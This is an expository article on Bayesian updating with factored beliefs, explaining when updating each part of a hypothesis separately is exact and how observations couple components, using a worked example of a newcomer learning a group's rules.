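# Bayesian learning with a product of marginals: updating the parts of a hypothesis separately, and when that is sound

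## Hypotheses with many parts, and what a factored belief stores

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each of several rival hypotheses and, after an observation, shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made the observation more likely. When a hypothesis has many parts, every combination of parts is a separate hypothesis, and there are soon too many combinations to store a probability for each. A common solution is to store a probability for each part instead and treat the parts as independent. This sometimes introduces no error, but when it does introduce one, its size and even its direction depend on how the learner carries out the update.

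Suppose a newcomer to a group has to learn its rules by watching what people do and avoid doing. There are 20 candidate rules (such as shoes off indoors, pay whoever cleans the river, and leave the last apple on the tree), and any subset of them might be in force. Each candidate rule is a *component*, one part of a larger hypothesis, and here it has two possible values, holds or does not hold. A *joint hypothesis* gives a value to every component, for example "rules 1, 4 and 17 hold and the others do not".

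With n yes/no components there are 2^n joint hypotheses. Twenty rules give 1,048,576 of them, which a laptop can easily store. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) gave their simulated newcomers 68 candidate rules, which give about 3 × 10^20 combinations. A table with an eight-byte probability for each combination would fill more than two billion terabytes, and each additional rule would double its size. A list with one probability per rule has only 68 entries and grows by one entry with each additional rule.

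A larger example is the medical diagnosis model studied in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 2011; first published in 1999), which has roughly 600 diseases and 4,000 findings (symptoms, signs and test results). A patient can have several diseases at once, so the model has about 2^600 joint hypotheses, a number with 181 digits.

Bayes' rule itself is the same for a joint hypothesis h as for any other. After an observation E,

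$$P(h \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(E \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here P(h) is the *prior*, the probability of h before the observation; P(E | h) is the *likelihood*, the probability of E if h is true; and P(h | E) is the *posterior*, the probability of h after the observation. Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule* describes a bathtub full of coins. Half are fair, a third land heads with probability 3/4, and a sixth land heads with probability 1/4. Someone draws a coin at random and flips tails, heads, tails. Multiplying each prior by the probability of that sequence gives the three types, in that order, weights in the ratio 24 : 6 : 9, so the coin is fair with probability 24/39, or about 62 per cent.

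The last step divides by the sum of all the weights. This is trivial with three coins, but with 68 rules the sum has 3 × 10^20 terms. The sum is called the *evidence*, and *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016), a review of approximation methods for statisticians, explains that it is what makes such inference hard.

Keeping one number per rule reduces storage, but it doesn't by itself reduce this computation. To find the true probability that rule 5 holds, the learner has to add up the posteriors of all the joint hypotheses that include rule 5, which is half the table. Special structure can shorten the sum. Heckerman (2013), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, which dates from 1989, found an exact method for the diagnosis model whose running time grows exponentially with the number of positive findings instead of the number of diseases.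 This is a large gain for a patient with nine positive findings, but for a set of difficult cases with a median of 36 positive findings, Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that the method would take 50 years on average with the computers of their day. The learner therefore needs separate ways to reduce storage and computation.

### What the short list leaves out

A *marginal* is the probability distribution of one component, obtained by summing over all the others. Suppose the newcomer is considering two possible rules, shoes off indoors and feet off the furniture, and suspects that a houseproud group has both and an easygoing group has neither. The middle column of the table shows such a belief.

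| Joint hypothesis | Joint belief | Product of marginals |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules hold | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Only the shoe rule holds | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Only the furniture rule holds | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Neither holds | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The marginal probability of the shoe rule is 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.5, and the furniture rule's is also 0.5. Two components are *independent* when the probability of every combination equals the product of the marginals. These two are not independent, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and the joint belief has 0.40 in the top row. *Coupling* means any dependence between components in a joint posterior. The dependence can also be negative, as in *explaining away*, where support for one cause of an observation lowers the probability of another.

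A *factored belief* consists of one distribution per component, which the learner multiplies together to get its belief about the whole hypothesis. The distributions can come from anywhere, so probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 would make a factored belief about the two rules, though a poor one. The *product of marginals*, shown in the right-hand column, is the factored belief whose factors are the true marginals of the joint posterior. It gives each rule exactly the right probability but loses the dependence between them. If a newcomer with the joint belief learns for certain that the shoe rule holds, they will raise the probability of the furniture rule from 0.5 to 0.8, while a newcomer with the factored belief will leave it at 0.5.

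The usual measure of such a loss is the *KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), which gauges how badly one distribution stands in for another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_h p(h) \log \frac{p(h)}{q(h)}$$

KL(p‖q) is zero only when p and q are identical. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. The order of p and q matters because the average is taken under the first distribution. If p is the joint belief in the table and q is the product of marginals, KL(p‖q) is 0.28 bits and KL(q‖p) is 0.32 bits.

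That gap is small, but *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) explains that the two directions penalise different faults. The forward direction, KL(p‖q), becomes infinite if q gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under p, and the reverse direction, KL(q‖p), becomes infinite if q gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under p.

*Total correlation* is the forward divergence from a joint distribution to the product of its marginals, so the table's joint belief has a total correlation of 0.28 bits. Entropies give the same figure. Each rule has one bit of entropy on its own, for a sum of 2 bits, but the pair has only 1.72 bits. The difference of 0.28 bits is the information each rule provides about the other. Total correlation is zero exactly when all the components are independent.

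The total correlation can also grow with the number of components. Suppose ten rules either all hold or all fail, with equal probability. Each marginal is then 0.5, and the total correlation is nine bits. The product of marginals gives "all ten hold" a probability of 1 in 1,024, but the true probability is 1 in 2.

### Independence of what?

Three assumptions go by the name of independence in this subject, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

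The components of a hypothesis may be independent in the prior. P(h) is then a product of one factor per component, and learning only that one component holds doesn't change the probabilities of the others. Heckerman assumes that diseases are independent in this way, but concedes that this isn't quite true because some diseases cause others.

Using a factored belief means assuming that the components are independent in the posterior. Whether they are depends on both the prior and what the learner has observed.

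If two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, are independent given a hypothesis h, the probability of seeing both under h is P(E₁ | h) × P(E₂ | h). When the hypotheses are simple categories, such as spam and personal mail, this is the naive Bayes assumption. It concerns the observations and does not constrain the parts of h.

Arbital gives an example of naive Bayes failing. At a workshop, one participant had taken another to a museum and, on a different day, to see their workplace. An onlooker estimated that each outing was 12 times as likely if the two were romantically involved, multiplied by 12 twice, and concluded that they almost certainly were. They turned out to be childhood acquaintances. The onlooker had counted much the same evidence twice. If two people who aren't a couple have gone to a museum together, they evidently have some other reason to spend time together, which makes a second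 outing less surprising.

This hypothesis had just one component, romance or no romance, so coupling between components could not have contributed to the mistake. Conversely, components can become coupled after a single observation, when there is nothing to count twice. The diagnosis model, a large-scale example, assumes that diseases are independent in the prior and that findings are independent given the diseases. Jaakkola and Jordan show that the posterior over diseases remains a product only if all the findings are negative, because positive findings couple the diseases. So the assumptions about the prior and the evidence can both hold while the one about the posterior fails.

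### The true marginals and the best-fitting product

It would be natural to suppose that the product of marginals is simply the best factored belief available. In the forward direction it is. For any product q with factors qᵢ, the divergence splits in two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}\Big(p \,\Big\|\, \prod_i p_i\Big) + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, q_i)$$

where pᵢ is the true marginal of component i. *Does More Retrieved Evidence Help Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Diffusion Language Models?* (2026), a paper on language models that fill in several words of a text at once, gives a short proof. The first term on the right is the total correlation, which no choice of q can reduce. The sum is zero when every factor equals the true marginal and positive otherwise. So the product of marginals wins, and total correlation is the price that remains.

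Most approximation methods minimise the reverse direction, because it is easier to work with when p itself is out of reach. The product q that minimises KL(q‖p) is the *mean-field approximation*, and its factors need not be the true marginals. Suppose the newcomer knows that the group drives either on the left or on the right, never both, with even odds. The product of marginals gives each rule 0.5, and so spends half its probability on "both" and "neither", which are impossible. In the reverse direction that is an infinite error. The only products that avoid it are certain of one rule and certain that the other is false. Either of them is a mean-field approximation, at a divergence of one bit, and each is wildly overconfident about both rules. (For the shoes and the furniture, where the tie is looser, the two products happen to coincide.)

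The same thing happens less dramatically with continuous quantities. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) compares the two directions for bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. Minimising KL(p‖q) reproduces the variance of each quantity. Minimising KL(q‖p) reproduces the marginal precisions, which reflect how uncertain each quantity would be if all the others were known. This understates the learner's uncertainty. For two quantities with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, minimising KL(q‖p) gives each mean-field factor a variance of 0.19.

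Margossian and colleagues also prove that when the components of p are correlated, any factored approximation can match at most one of the marginal variances, the marginal precisions and the overall spread of the joint distribution. The best product therefore depends on what the learner wants from it, and a learner who wants each component's probability should use the true marginals.

The literature uses these terms more loosely. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call their factored belief mean-field, although their newcomers update each rule as if it were the only one in force. This is a *single-component update*, which applies Bayes' rule to one component while holding all the others at a fixed default value. A more careful learner might update the joint belief, replace the result with the product of its marginals (a step called *projection*), and carry only that product into the next observation.

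### From magnets to belief networks

The name "mean field" comes from physics. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, traces the idea to Johannes van der Waals, whose 1873 equation for fluids uses one average term for the pull of all the molecules on each other. Pierre Curie drew on it for a theory of magnets, and Pierre Weiss then took the decisive step of replacing the fluctuating magnetism of an atom's neighbours with its average. Each atom then sits in a steady field, and the physicist can treat it alone. Kadanoff notes that for a one-dimensional chain of atoms, this method predicts an ordering that never occurs. Carsten Peterson and James Anderson brought the method to neural networks in 1987. Blei and colleagues consider theirs arguably the first procedure of its kind for a particular model. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp reached a similar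 algorithm separately in 1993. In 1996, Saul, Jaakkola and Jordan's *Mean Field Theory for Sigmoid Belief Networks* extended the method to belief networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Their version, which no longer needed the physics, chooses the product q that minimises KL(q‖p) among all products.

### Two causes and one observation

The running example is about the smallest coupled problem possible. It has two possible causes, A and B, which are independent in the prior and each have prior probability 0.2. An observation E has probability 0.9 if at least one cause holds and 0.1 if neither does. For the newcomer, A might be a rule against stripping a tree bare and B a rule against picking fruit on a neighbour's land. E is then seeing a hungry resident walk past a neighbour's tree with one apple left on it.

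| Joint hypothesis | Prior | Probability of E |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.64 | 0.1 |

As a simplification, E is no more likely with both causes than with one. In the *noisy-OR*, the rule that Heckerman uses for diseases, each cause that is present has its own chance to produce the finding. Under that rule, with an added chance of 0.1 that E happens without either cause, the probability in the top row would be about 0.99. Keeping it at 0.9 shortens the arithmetic and changes little else.

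Before E, the two marginals, 0.2 and 0.2, determine every entry in the prior column, since each entry is a product of marginals. After E, two numbers may no longer be enough to give the probability of A, the probability of B, and the probability that both hold.

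## When updating the parts separately is exact

Whether two numbers are still enough depends on the likelihood. Suppose the prior is a product with one factor per component. The posterior is then also a product if and only if the likelihood of all the data D has the form

$$P(D \mid h) = g_1(h_1)\,g_2(h_2)\cdots g_n(h_n)$$

for every joint hypothesis h with a positive prior probability. Here hᵢ is the value that h gives to component i, and gᵢ is a function of that component alone. The gᵢ don't have to be probabilities.

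To see that this form is sufficient, multiply it by the prior. The weight of each joint hypothesis becomes a product of terms Pᵢ(hᵢ)gᵢ(hᵢ). Bayes' rule divides by the sum of these weights, and that sum splits too:

$$\sum_h \prod_i P_i(h_i)\,g_i(h_i) = \prod_i \sum_{h_i} P_i(h_i)\,g_i(h_i)$$

The learner can therefore update and normalise each factor on its own:

$$P_i(h_i \mid D) = \frac{P_i(h_i)\,g_i(h_i)}{\sum_{v} P_i(v)\,g_i(v)}$$

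With 68 yes/no rules, 68 sums of two terms each replace the unmanageable sum over joint hypotheses.

The form is also necessary. Suppose the posterior is a product with factors Qᵢ(hᵢ). By Bayes' rule, the likelihood equals P(D) times the posterior divided by the prior, which is P(D) times a product of the ratios Qᵢ(hᵢ)/Pᵢ(hᵢ), each of which depends on one component. The condition covers only hypotheses with positive prior probability because the division is undefined elsewhere. For example, a learner who is already certain that B is false can keep a factored belief about A and B whatever the likelihoods are.

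When all four combinations of A and B are possible, the likelihood splits exactly when its value for "both" times its value for "neither" equals its value for "A only" times its value for "B only". The likelihood of E does not split, since 0.9 × 0.1 is 0.09 and 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81.

Updating the rules separately is exact when each observation bears on only one of them. Suppose that instead of E, the newcomer sees a resident leave the last apple on a tree in the resident's own garden, where the rule about neighbours' land (B) is irrelevant. The newcomer then sees another hungry resident walk past a neighbour's tree full of apples, where the rule about stripping trees bare (A) is irrelevant. Let each sighting have probability 0.9 if the relevant rule holds and 0.1 if it doesn't.

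| Joint hypothesis | Prior | Probability of both sightings | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.0324 | 0.479 |
| A only | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.0144 | 0.213 |
| B only | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.0144 | 0.213 |
| Neither | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.0064 | 0.095 |

Updating A alone gives 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 0.692, and updating B alone gives the same value. The square of 0.692 is 0.479, which matches the top row. The weights in the fourth column add up to 0.0676, the product of the two separate normalising sums (0.26 × 0.26).

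The condition applies to all the data together, so two observations that each fail it can occasionally satisfy it jointly. Suppose that after E the newcomer hears a resident say that the group adopted either both rules or neither, and that the resident would say this with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The combined likelihoods, in the order of the table, are 0.81, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.09, which do split. This requires the numbers to match by chance, so a learner normally has to rely on each observation splitting by itself.

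The condition is easiest to satisfy when each component has its own data. fiveMinuteStats (2017), a set of online teaching notes, gives the example of estimating how common a genetic variant is among elephants at each of several places on the genome. Each place has its own counts, so each frequency gets its own update. According to the notes, this is reasonable only if the places are far apart on the genome and the elephants mate at random.

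The likelihood can split even when two parts of the data depend strongly on each other. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, III. Marginalization* (2023) describes likelihoods with two factors: the probability of one part of the data, which involves one parameter, and the probability of the rest given that part, which involves another.

Whether separate updating is exact also depends on how the learner divides the hypothesis into components. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, imagine Alice, who comes from Wales but has spent her life in a cell and has no idea how many people live in Wales or the USA. On their analysis, the likelihood of her evidence is proportional to the Welsh population divided by the total for both countries, which doesn't factor into separate functions of the two populations. If the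 components are the total and the Welsh share of it, the likelihood is proportional to the share alone. With a uniform prior on the share, Alice's probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Her belief about the total doesn't change, but only if the total and the share were independent in her prior. Brewer and colleagues warn that such independence is the exception in applications of their method.

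### Learning by counting

The most useful case of exact separate updating comes from Bayesian networks (also called belief networks). In a Bayesian network, each variable has arrows pointing to it from its *parents*, the variables it depends on directly, and a table of its probabilities given its parents' values. Suppose the learner knows the arrows but not the numbers in the tables. The components of the hypothesis are then the rows of the tables, and each row is an unknown probability distribution.

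*A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) gives two conditions under which the learner can update every row separately. The first is *parameter independence*, an assumption from Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen (1990) that the rows are independent in the prior. The second is that the data are complete, so every case has a value for every variable.

Suppose the newcomer watches residents pass a tree with one apple left. Each time, the newcomer notes whether an onlooker is present and whether the resident leaves the apple. The network has one arrow, from onlooker to apple. Its first table has one row, which gives the probability t that an onlooker is present. Its second table has two rows, which give the probability u that a resident leaves the apple when there is an onlooker and the probability v that one does so when alone.

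Among the first 18 residents, eight have an onlooker and seven of those leave the apple. Ten are alone and two of those leave it. The likelihood is

$$t^8(1-t)^{10} \times u^7(1-u) \times v^2(1-v)^8$$

which has one factor for each unknown.

The *beta distribution*, Beta(α, β), is a convenient prior for an unknown probability. Its two parameters act like counts of earlier successes and failures. Its mean is α/(α + β), and Beta(1, 1) makes all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. To update it, the learner adds the number of new successes to α and the number of new failures to β. The *Dirichlet distribution* extends this to variables with more than two values, with one count per value.

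| Unknown probability | Prior | Counts (yes, no) | Posterior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t: an onlooker is present | Beta(1, 1) | 8, 10 | Beta(9, 11) | 0.45 |
| u: leaves the apple, with an onlooker | Beta(1, 1) | 7, 1 | Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 |
| v: leaves the apple, alone | Beta(1, 1) | 2, 8 | Beta(3, 9) | 0.25 |

No count is used in more than one row's update. The unknowns are still independent, so predictions are also easy to compute. The probability that the next resident has an onlooker and leaves the apple is 0.45 × 0.80, or 0.36. The evidence, which is the probability of these 18 observations in their particular order, is also a product with one fraction from each row, 1/831,402 × 1/72 × 1/495.

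Parameter independence makes the updates separate, and the Dirichlet only makes each one easy to compute. Heckerman's tutorial considers a thumbtack that may have come from a magic shop and so could be heavily weighted towards either side. A mixture of several beta distributions describes this belief better than a single one does. Using such a mixture for one row would complicate the arithmetic for that row but not for the others.

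A learner's other assumptions can also require a Dirichlet prior. The learner might not know which way an arrow points and might believe that the data can't settle it, because both directions allow the same joint distributions. *Likelihoods and Parameter Priors for Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman and Geiger, 1995) shows that if this learner also assumes parameter independence, the prior for unrestricted tables has to be a Dirichlet.

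### Environments whose transitions factor

The same counting works for a learner that acts. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a standard model of such a learner's environment, with a set of states, a set of actions, rewards, and a probability for each transition from one state to another under each action. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) defines a *factored* MDP as one in which each state is a list of components, and gives the classic example of an administrator in charge of n machines, each either working or broken. In the usual version, each machine's next condition depends on the current conditions of only a few machines, so a Bayesian network with small tables can describe the transitions.

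Ross and Pineau (2012), in *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains*, simulated this problem. A working computer fails with probability 1/30 at each step, and each failed neighbour adds a further 1/10 chance. A failed computer stays down until the administrator reboots it. Each working computer earns one point per step, and each reboot subtracts one. The learner doesn't know the failure probabilities, but it sees every computer's condition before and after each step, so its data are complete. Given the wiring, each transition adds one to a single count for each computer. The learner's choice of action doesn't disturb this, because the choice depends on what the learner has already seen and not directly on the unknown probabilities.

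Factoring the transition table greatly reduces storage. Ten computers in a line have 1,024 joint states, so an unrestricted table for one action would have 1,047,552 free probabilities. In the factored version, each computer's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its neighbours. The eight inner computers need eight probabilities each and the two end computers need four each, for a total of 72.

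A learner with fewer unknowns also needs less data. Ross and Pineau compared a learner that knew the wiring with one whose tables allowed every computer to depend on all the others, which takes 10,240 probabilities for ten computers. On the line of ten, the first learner was performing optimally within 200 steps, and the second took much longer. On a branching network of 13 computers, the second hadn't improved after 1,500 steps.

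*Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) gives a corresponding theoretical result about *regret*, the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy. Any algorithm that must handle every MDP has regret of at least order √(SAT) on some of them, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the elapsed time. If the learner knows how the MDP factors, its regret can instead scale polynomially with the number of parameters in the factored description, a number that may be exponentially smaller than S or A.

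A learner that updates exactly can still learn slowly. In a third network, Ross and Pineau connected 12 computers as two groups of six, with every computer linked to all the others in its group, so each computer's table has at least 64 rows. A learner that had to discover the wiring predicted the system better early on than the one that knew it, because it started with simpler, partly wrong networks that have fewer rows to fill. Parameter independence makes large tables slow to learn. If the rows are independent in the prior, observing what happens with two failed neighbours doesn't improve the estimate for three, even though the true probabilities follow a simple formula.

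Factored transitions don't make planning easy either. Ross and Pineau point out that the long-run value of a state generally doesn't split into parts the way the transitions do.

### How the split fails

A missing value is enough to break the split. Suppose a nineteenth resident leaves the apple, but the newcomer's view is partly blocked and they can't tell whether there was an onlooker. The likelihood of this case is

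$$t\,u + (1-t)\,v$$

This is a sum of two products, and it isn't a product of functions of t, u and v. On the current estimates, an onlooker was present with probability 0.36/0.4975, or 72 per cent. The exact posterior is therefore a mixture of two factored beliefs:

| Weight | t | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 (onlooker present) | Beta(10, 11) | Beta(9, 2) | Beta(3, 9) |
| 0.28 (resident alone) | Beta(9, 12) | Beta(8, 2) | Beta(4, 9) |

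The three unknowns are now coupled. If the newcomer later learned that v is 0.1, the nineteenth resident would probably have had an onlooker, and the estimate of u would be 0.816. If v turned out to be 0.5, the estimate would be 0.810. The difference is tiny because only one of the 19 cases is incomplete. But each further incomplete case can split every term of the mixture again, and according to Heckerman's tutorial, the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of such cases.

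Not every gap does this. If the newcomer had seen the onlooker but missed what the resident did, the likelihood would be just t, and the belief would stay factored. This assumes that the gap has nothing to do with the missing value. The tutorial's counterexample is a drug trial in which a patient drops out because of side effects, so the missing result is itself evidence.

One shortcut is to split the uncertain case, adding 0.72 to the counts for an onlooker and 0.28 to the counts for a resident alone. This keeps the belief factored but makes it approximate. Chickering and Heckerman (2013), in *Efficient Approximations for the Marginal Likelihood of Incomplete Data Given a Bayesian Network*, tested several approximations to the evidence for networks with one variable that the learner never observes. A score based on fractional counts like these was one of the two most accurate. They couldn't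 compute the exact evidence, so they judged accuracy against an approximation that takes more computation.

Uncertainty about the arrows has a similar effect. Suppose the newcomer starts out thinking that onlookers are as likely to matter as not, and that u and v are the same number if they don't. The first 18 cases favour the arrow by about 26 to 1. In the posterior, u and v are independent with probability 0.96 and identical with probability 0.04. Learning that v is exactly 0.5 would raise the probability that they are identical from 0.04 to 0.22 and lower the estimate of u from 0.79 to 0.73.

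With many variables, there are too many possible networks to list. Ross and Pineau kept a sample of eight or ten, updated the counts exactly within each, and reweighted the networks by how well they predicted each transition. Their learner's belief was thus a mixture of factored beliefs, and only the updates within each network were exact.

Finally, an observation can depend on several components at once, even when nothing is missing and the learner knows the structure. For example, E depends on both A and B, which become competing explanations once E is observed.

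### Experiments that isolate a component

A learner can avoid some of this by intervening. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (Heckerman 2013, dating from 1995) distinguishes observing a variable from *setting* it, or forcing it to a value without side effects on the rest of the system. For example, draining the fluid from a car's battery sets the battery to "bad". Blowing up the car doesn't count as setting the battery, because it also empties the fuel tank.

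In the apple example, the newcomer could stand by the tree in plain view. An onlooker is then certainly present, so the likelihood that the next resident leaves the apple is just u. Only the row for u changes. The newcomer shouldn't update t, because their own presence is no evidence of how often other people are around. The two sightings in the garden and by the laden tree also let the newcomer update A and B separately, without an intervention, because the newcomer looked where only one of the rules could matter.

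Isolating experiments keep a factored belief exact, but they don't undo earlier coupling. The quick test for A and B works on the joint belief as well as on the likelihood. The ratio is the probability of "both" times the probability of "neither", divided by the probability of "A only" times the probability of "B only". It is 1 for any factored belief, and after E it is 1/9. Evidence about A alone multiplies the top and bottom by the same amount, so the ratio stays at 1/9 however much of this evidence the newcomer collects. The coupling eventually becomes harmless, because the total correlation goes to zero as A becomes certain. But a learner who wants exact separate updates throughout has to isolate the components from the start.

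Some kinds of dependence can't be detected by any experiment. Whether a person would get lung cancer if they quit smoking is clearly related to whether they would get it if they continued, but nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Heckerman shows that a learner can treat the two outcomes as independent and still get the correct probability of cancer for each choice. The learner will be wrong only about questions that involve both outcomes, such as whether someone who quit and got cancer would also have got it if they had continued.

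### What independent mechanisms justify

Parameter independence is an assumption about the world, and the usual argument for it is causal. The principle of *independent causal mechanisms* holds that the process that produces a cause and the process that turns the cause into an effect do not influence or carry information about each other. *Do Finetti* (2024) traces forms of this idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1944.

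*Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) turns the principle into a theorem. The theorem applies to a sequence of pairs, such as patients' symptoms and doctors' diagnoses, in which the order of the pairs doesn't matter. It also requires that, once we know a patient's symptom, learning another patient's symptom without the diagnosis doesn't help to predict the first patient's diagnosis. It follows that the data behave as if one hidden parameter governs the symptoms, another governs the diagnoses given the symptoms, and the two parameters are statistically independent. This amounts to a product prior over the two tables.

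A product prior does not by itself guarantee a product posterior. Zhang, Zhang and Schölkopf (2015), in *Distinguishing Cause from Effect Based on Exogeneity*, set out the necessary conditions under the name *Bayesian cut*. The parameters for the cause and for the effect must be independent in the prior, the distribution of the cause must depend only on the first, and the distribution of the effect given the cause must depend only on the second. If any of these conditions fails, the parameters are dependent in the posterior. The learner must also observe both variables. The apple example satisfies all three conditions, but its tables still became dependent because one onlooker was hidden.

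The argument also depends on dividing the system along causal lines. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the cause follows a mixture of two bell curves and the effect is a linear function of the cause plus noise. The parameters separate when the model is written from cause to effect. If it is written from effect to cause, the two pieces share parameters, and no prior can make the pieces independent without leaving something out.

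Mechanisms are not always independent either. A strict group might post more onlookers and also raise its members to leave the last apple when alone, so t would carry information about v. Heckerman's example is a circuit with two components in series that can both fail if the circuit overheats. Adding the temperature to the model makes the two mechanisms independent again. But if nobody can measure the temperature, it is a missing value in every case, and the learner again has a mixture that grows with the data.

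## How one observation ties independent hypotheses together

The table gives the exact posterior in the running example. The weights in the third column add up to 0.388.

| Joint hypothesis | Prior | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Product of marginals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.093 | 0.215 |
| A only | 0.16 | 0.144 | 0.371 | 0.249 |
| B only | 0.16 | 0.144 | 0.371 | 0.249 |
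| Neither | 0.64 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 0.287 |

A and B now each have probability 0.093 + 0.371 = 0.464. Multiplying these marginals gives a probability of 0.215 that both rules hold, more than twice the true value of 0.093. The true probability that exactly one rule holds is 0.742, but the product gives 0.497.

The missing information matters as soon as the newcomer learns something about one of the rules. Suppose a resident confirms that A holds. The exact probability of B falls from 0.464 to 0.036/0.180 = 0.2, its value before E, because E has probability 0.9 whenever A holds, whether or not B does, so E is no longer evidence about B. If the resident instead says that A doesn't hold, the probability of B rises to 0.692, because B is the only remaining rule that could account for E. A newcomer with the factored belief leaves B at 0.464 in both cases.

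E raised the probability that both rules hold from 0.04 to 0.093, even though it coupled them negatively. The coupling is negative because 0.093 is less than the product of the two updated marginals.

### More of the same evidence

To see whether further sightings resolve this, suppose the newcomer sees E several times, with a different hungry resident each time, and that the residents' choices are independent given the rules. The last column of the table gives total correlation in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

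| Times E was seen | Both | A only (same for B only) | Neither | Marginal of each rule | "Both" in the product | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.640 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.371 | 0.165 | 0.464 | 0.215 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.109 | 0.435 | 0.021 | 0.544 | 0.296 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.443 | 0.002 | 0.554 | 0.307 | 0.39 |
| Limit | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0 | 0.556 | 0.309 | 0.41 |

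The marginals level off at 0.556, which is 0.2/0.36, the prior probability of A divided by the prior probability that at least one rule holds. After three sightings, the newcomer is almost certain that at least one rule holds. E has the same probability under all three remaining hypotheses, so seeing it again doesn't help distinguish them.

Meanwhile, each sighting strengthens the coupling. The ratio used earlier to test for it ("both" times "neither", divided by "A only" times "B only") shrinks by a factor of nine each time, from 1 to 1/9, 1/81 and 1/729. So more evidence doesn't by itself make a factored belief safer. In the limit, the product of marginals still gives "neither" a probability of 0.198, although the evidence has ruled it out.

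Suppose that after three sightings of E, the newcomer sees a hungry resident walk past a neighbour's tree full of apples. As before, this has probability 0.9 if B is true and 0.1 if it isn't, whether or not A is true. The exact probability of B rises from 0.554 to 0.918, and the exact probability of A falls from 0.554 to 0.265. A newcomer who started from the product of marginals would get the same 0.918 for B but leave A at 0.554.

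Coupling can also spread to rules that have no observation in common. In the example with a single sighting of E, suppose there is a third possible rule, C, against eating in the street, also with prior probability 0.2. The newcomer sees a hungry resident walk down a lane without touching the plentiful plums that hang over it from a neighbour's tree. Either B or C would explain this, which has probability 0.9 if at least one of them holds and 0.1 if neither does. After both observations, B has probability 0.750, and A and C have 0.323 each. If the newcomer then learns that A holds, the probability of C rises to 0.464, because A accounts for the apple, which makes B less likely and C a more likely explanation for the untouched plums.

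### Explaining away and its opposite

The drop in B on learning A is an instance of explaining away, which Judea Pearl made a standard topic in a 1988 book on reasoning with belief networks. In the usual illustration, seeing wet pavement makes both rain and a sprinkler more likely, and finding the sprinkler on then makes rain less likely. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 2013), a paper from 1993, gives a farming example. Spring fertiliser and summer weather are independent, but after an extremely good crop, learning that the weather was extraordinary makes it less likely that the farmer used an efficient fertiliser.

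Confirming one cause can also make another *more* likely, as Wellman and Henrion point out in *Explaining 'explaining away'* (1993). The property that decides between the two is *product synergy*, which for two yes/no causes is the sign of

$$P(E \mid \text{both})\,P(E \mid \text{neither}) - P(E \mid A\text{ only})\,P(E \mid B\text{ only})$$

Druzdzel and Henrion prove that if the causes are independent beforehand, E couples them negatively exactly when this quantity is negative. A positive value gives positive coupling, and zero gives none. (Zero is the condition for the likelihood to split.)

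| Kind of observation | Both | One only | Neither | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Negative (0.09 < 0.81) |
| Both rules are needed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive (0.09 > 0.01) |
| Each rule triples the probability | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | None (0.09 = 0.09) |

For the second row, suppose one possible rule requires people to pay whoever cleans the river and another requires them to settle debts in fruit. A basket of apples on the river cleaner's doorstep is likely only if both rules hold. If each rule has a prior probability of 0.2, seeing the basket raises it to 0.394. Learning that one rule holds then raises the other's probability to 0.692.

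How two causes couple can also depend on whether the effect occurs. In the noisy-OR, the effect is absent only if every cause fails to produce it. The probability of absence is therefore a product with one factor per cause, so an absent effect leaves the causes independent. This is why negative findings don't couple the causes in the diagnosis model. The probability that the effect is present is one minus that product, which doesn't factor by cause, and Druzdzel and Henrion show that the coupling is then negative.

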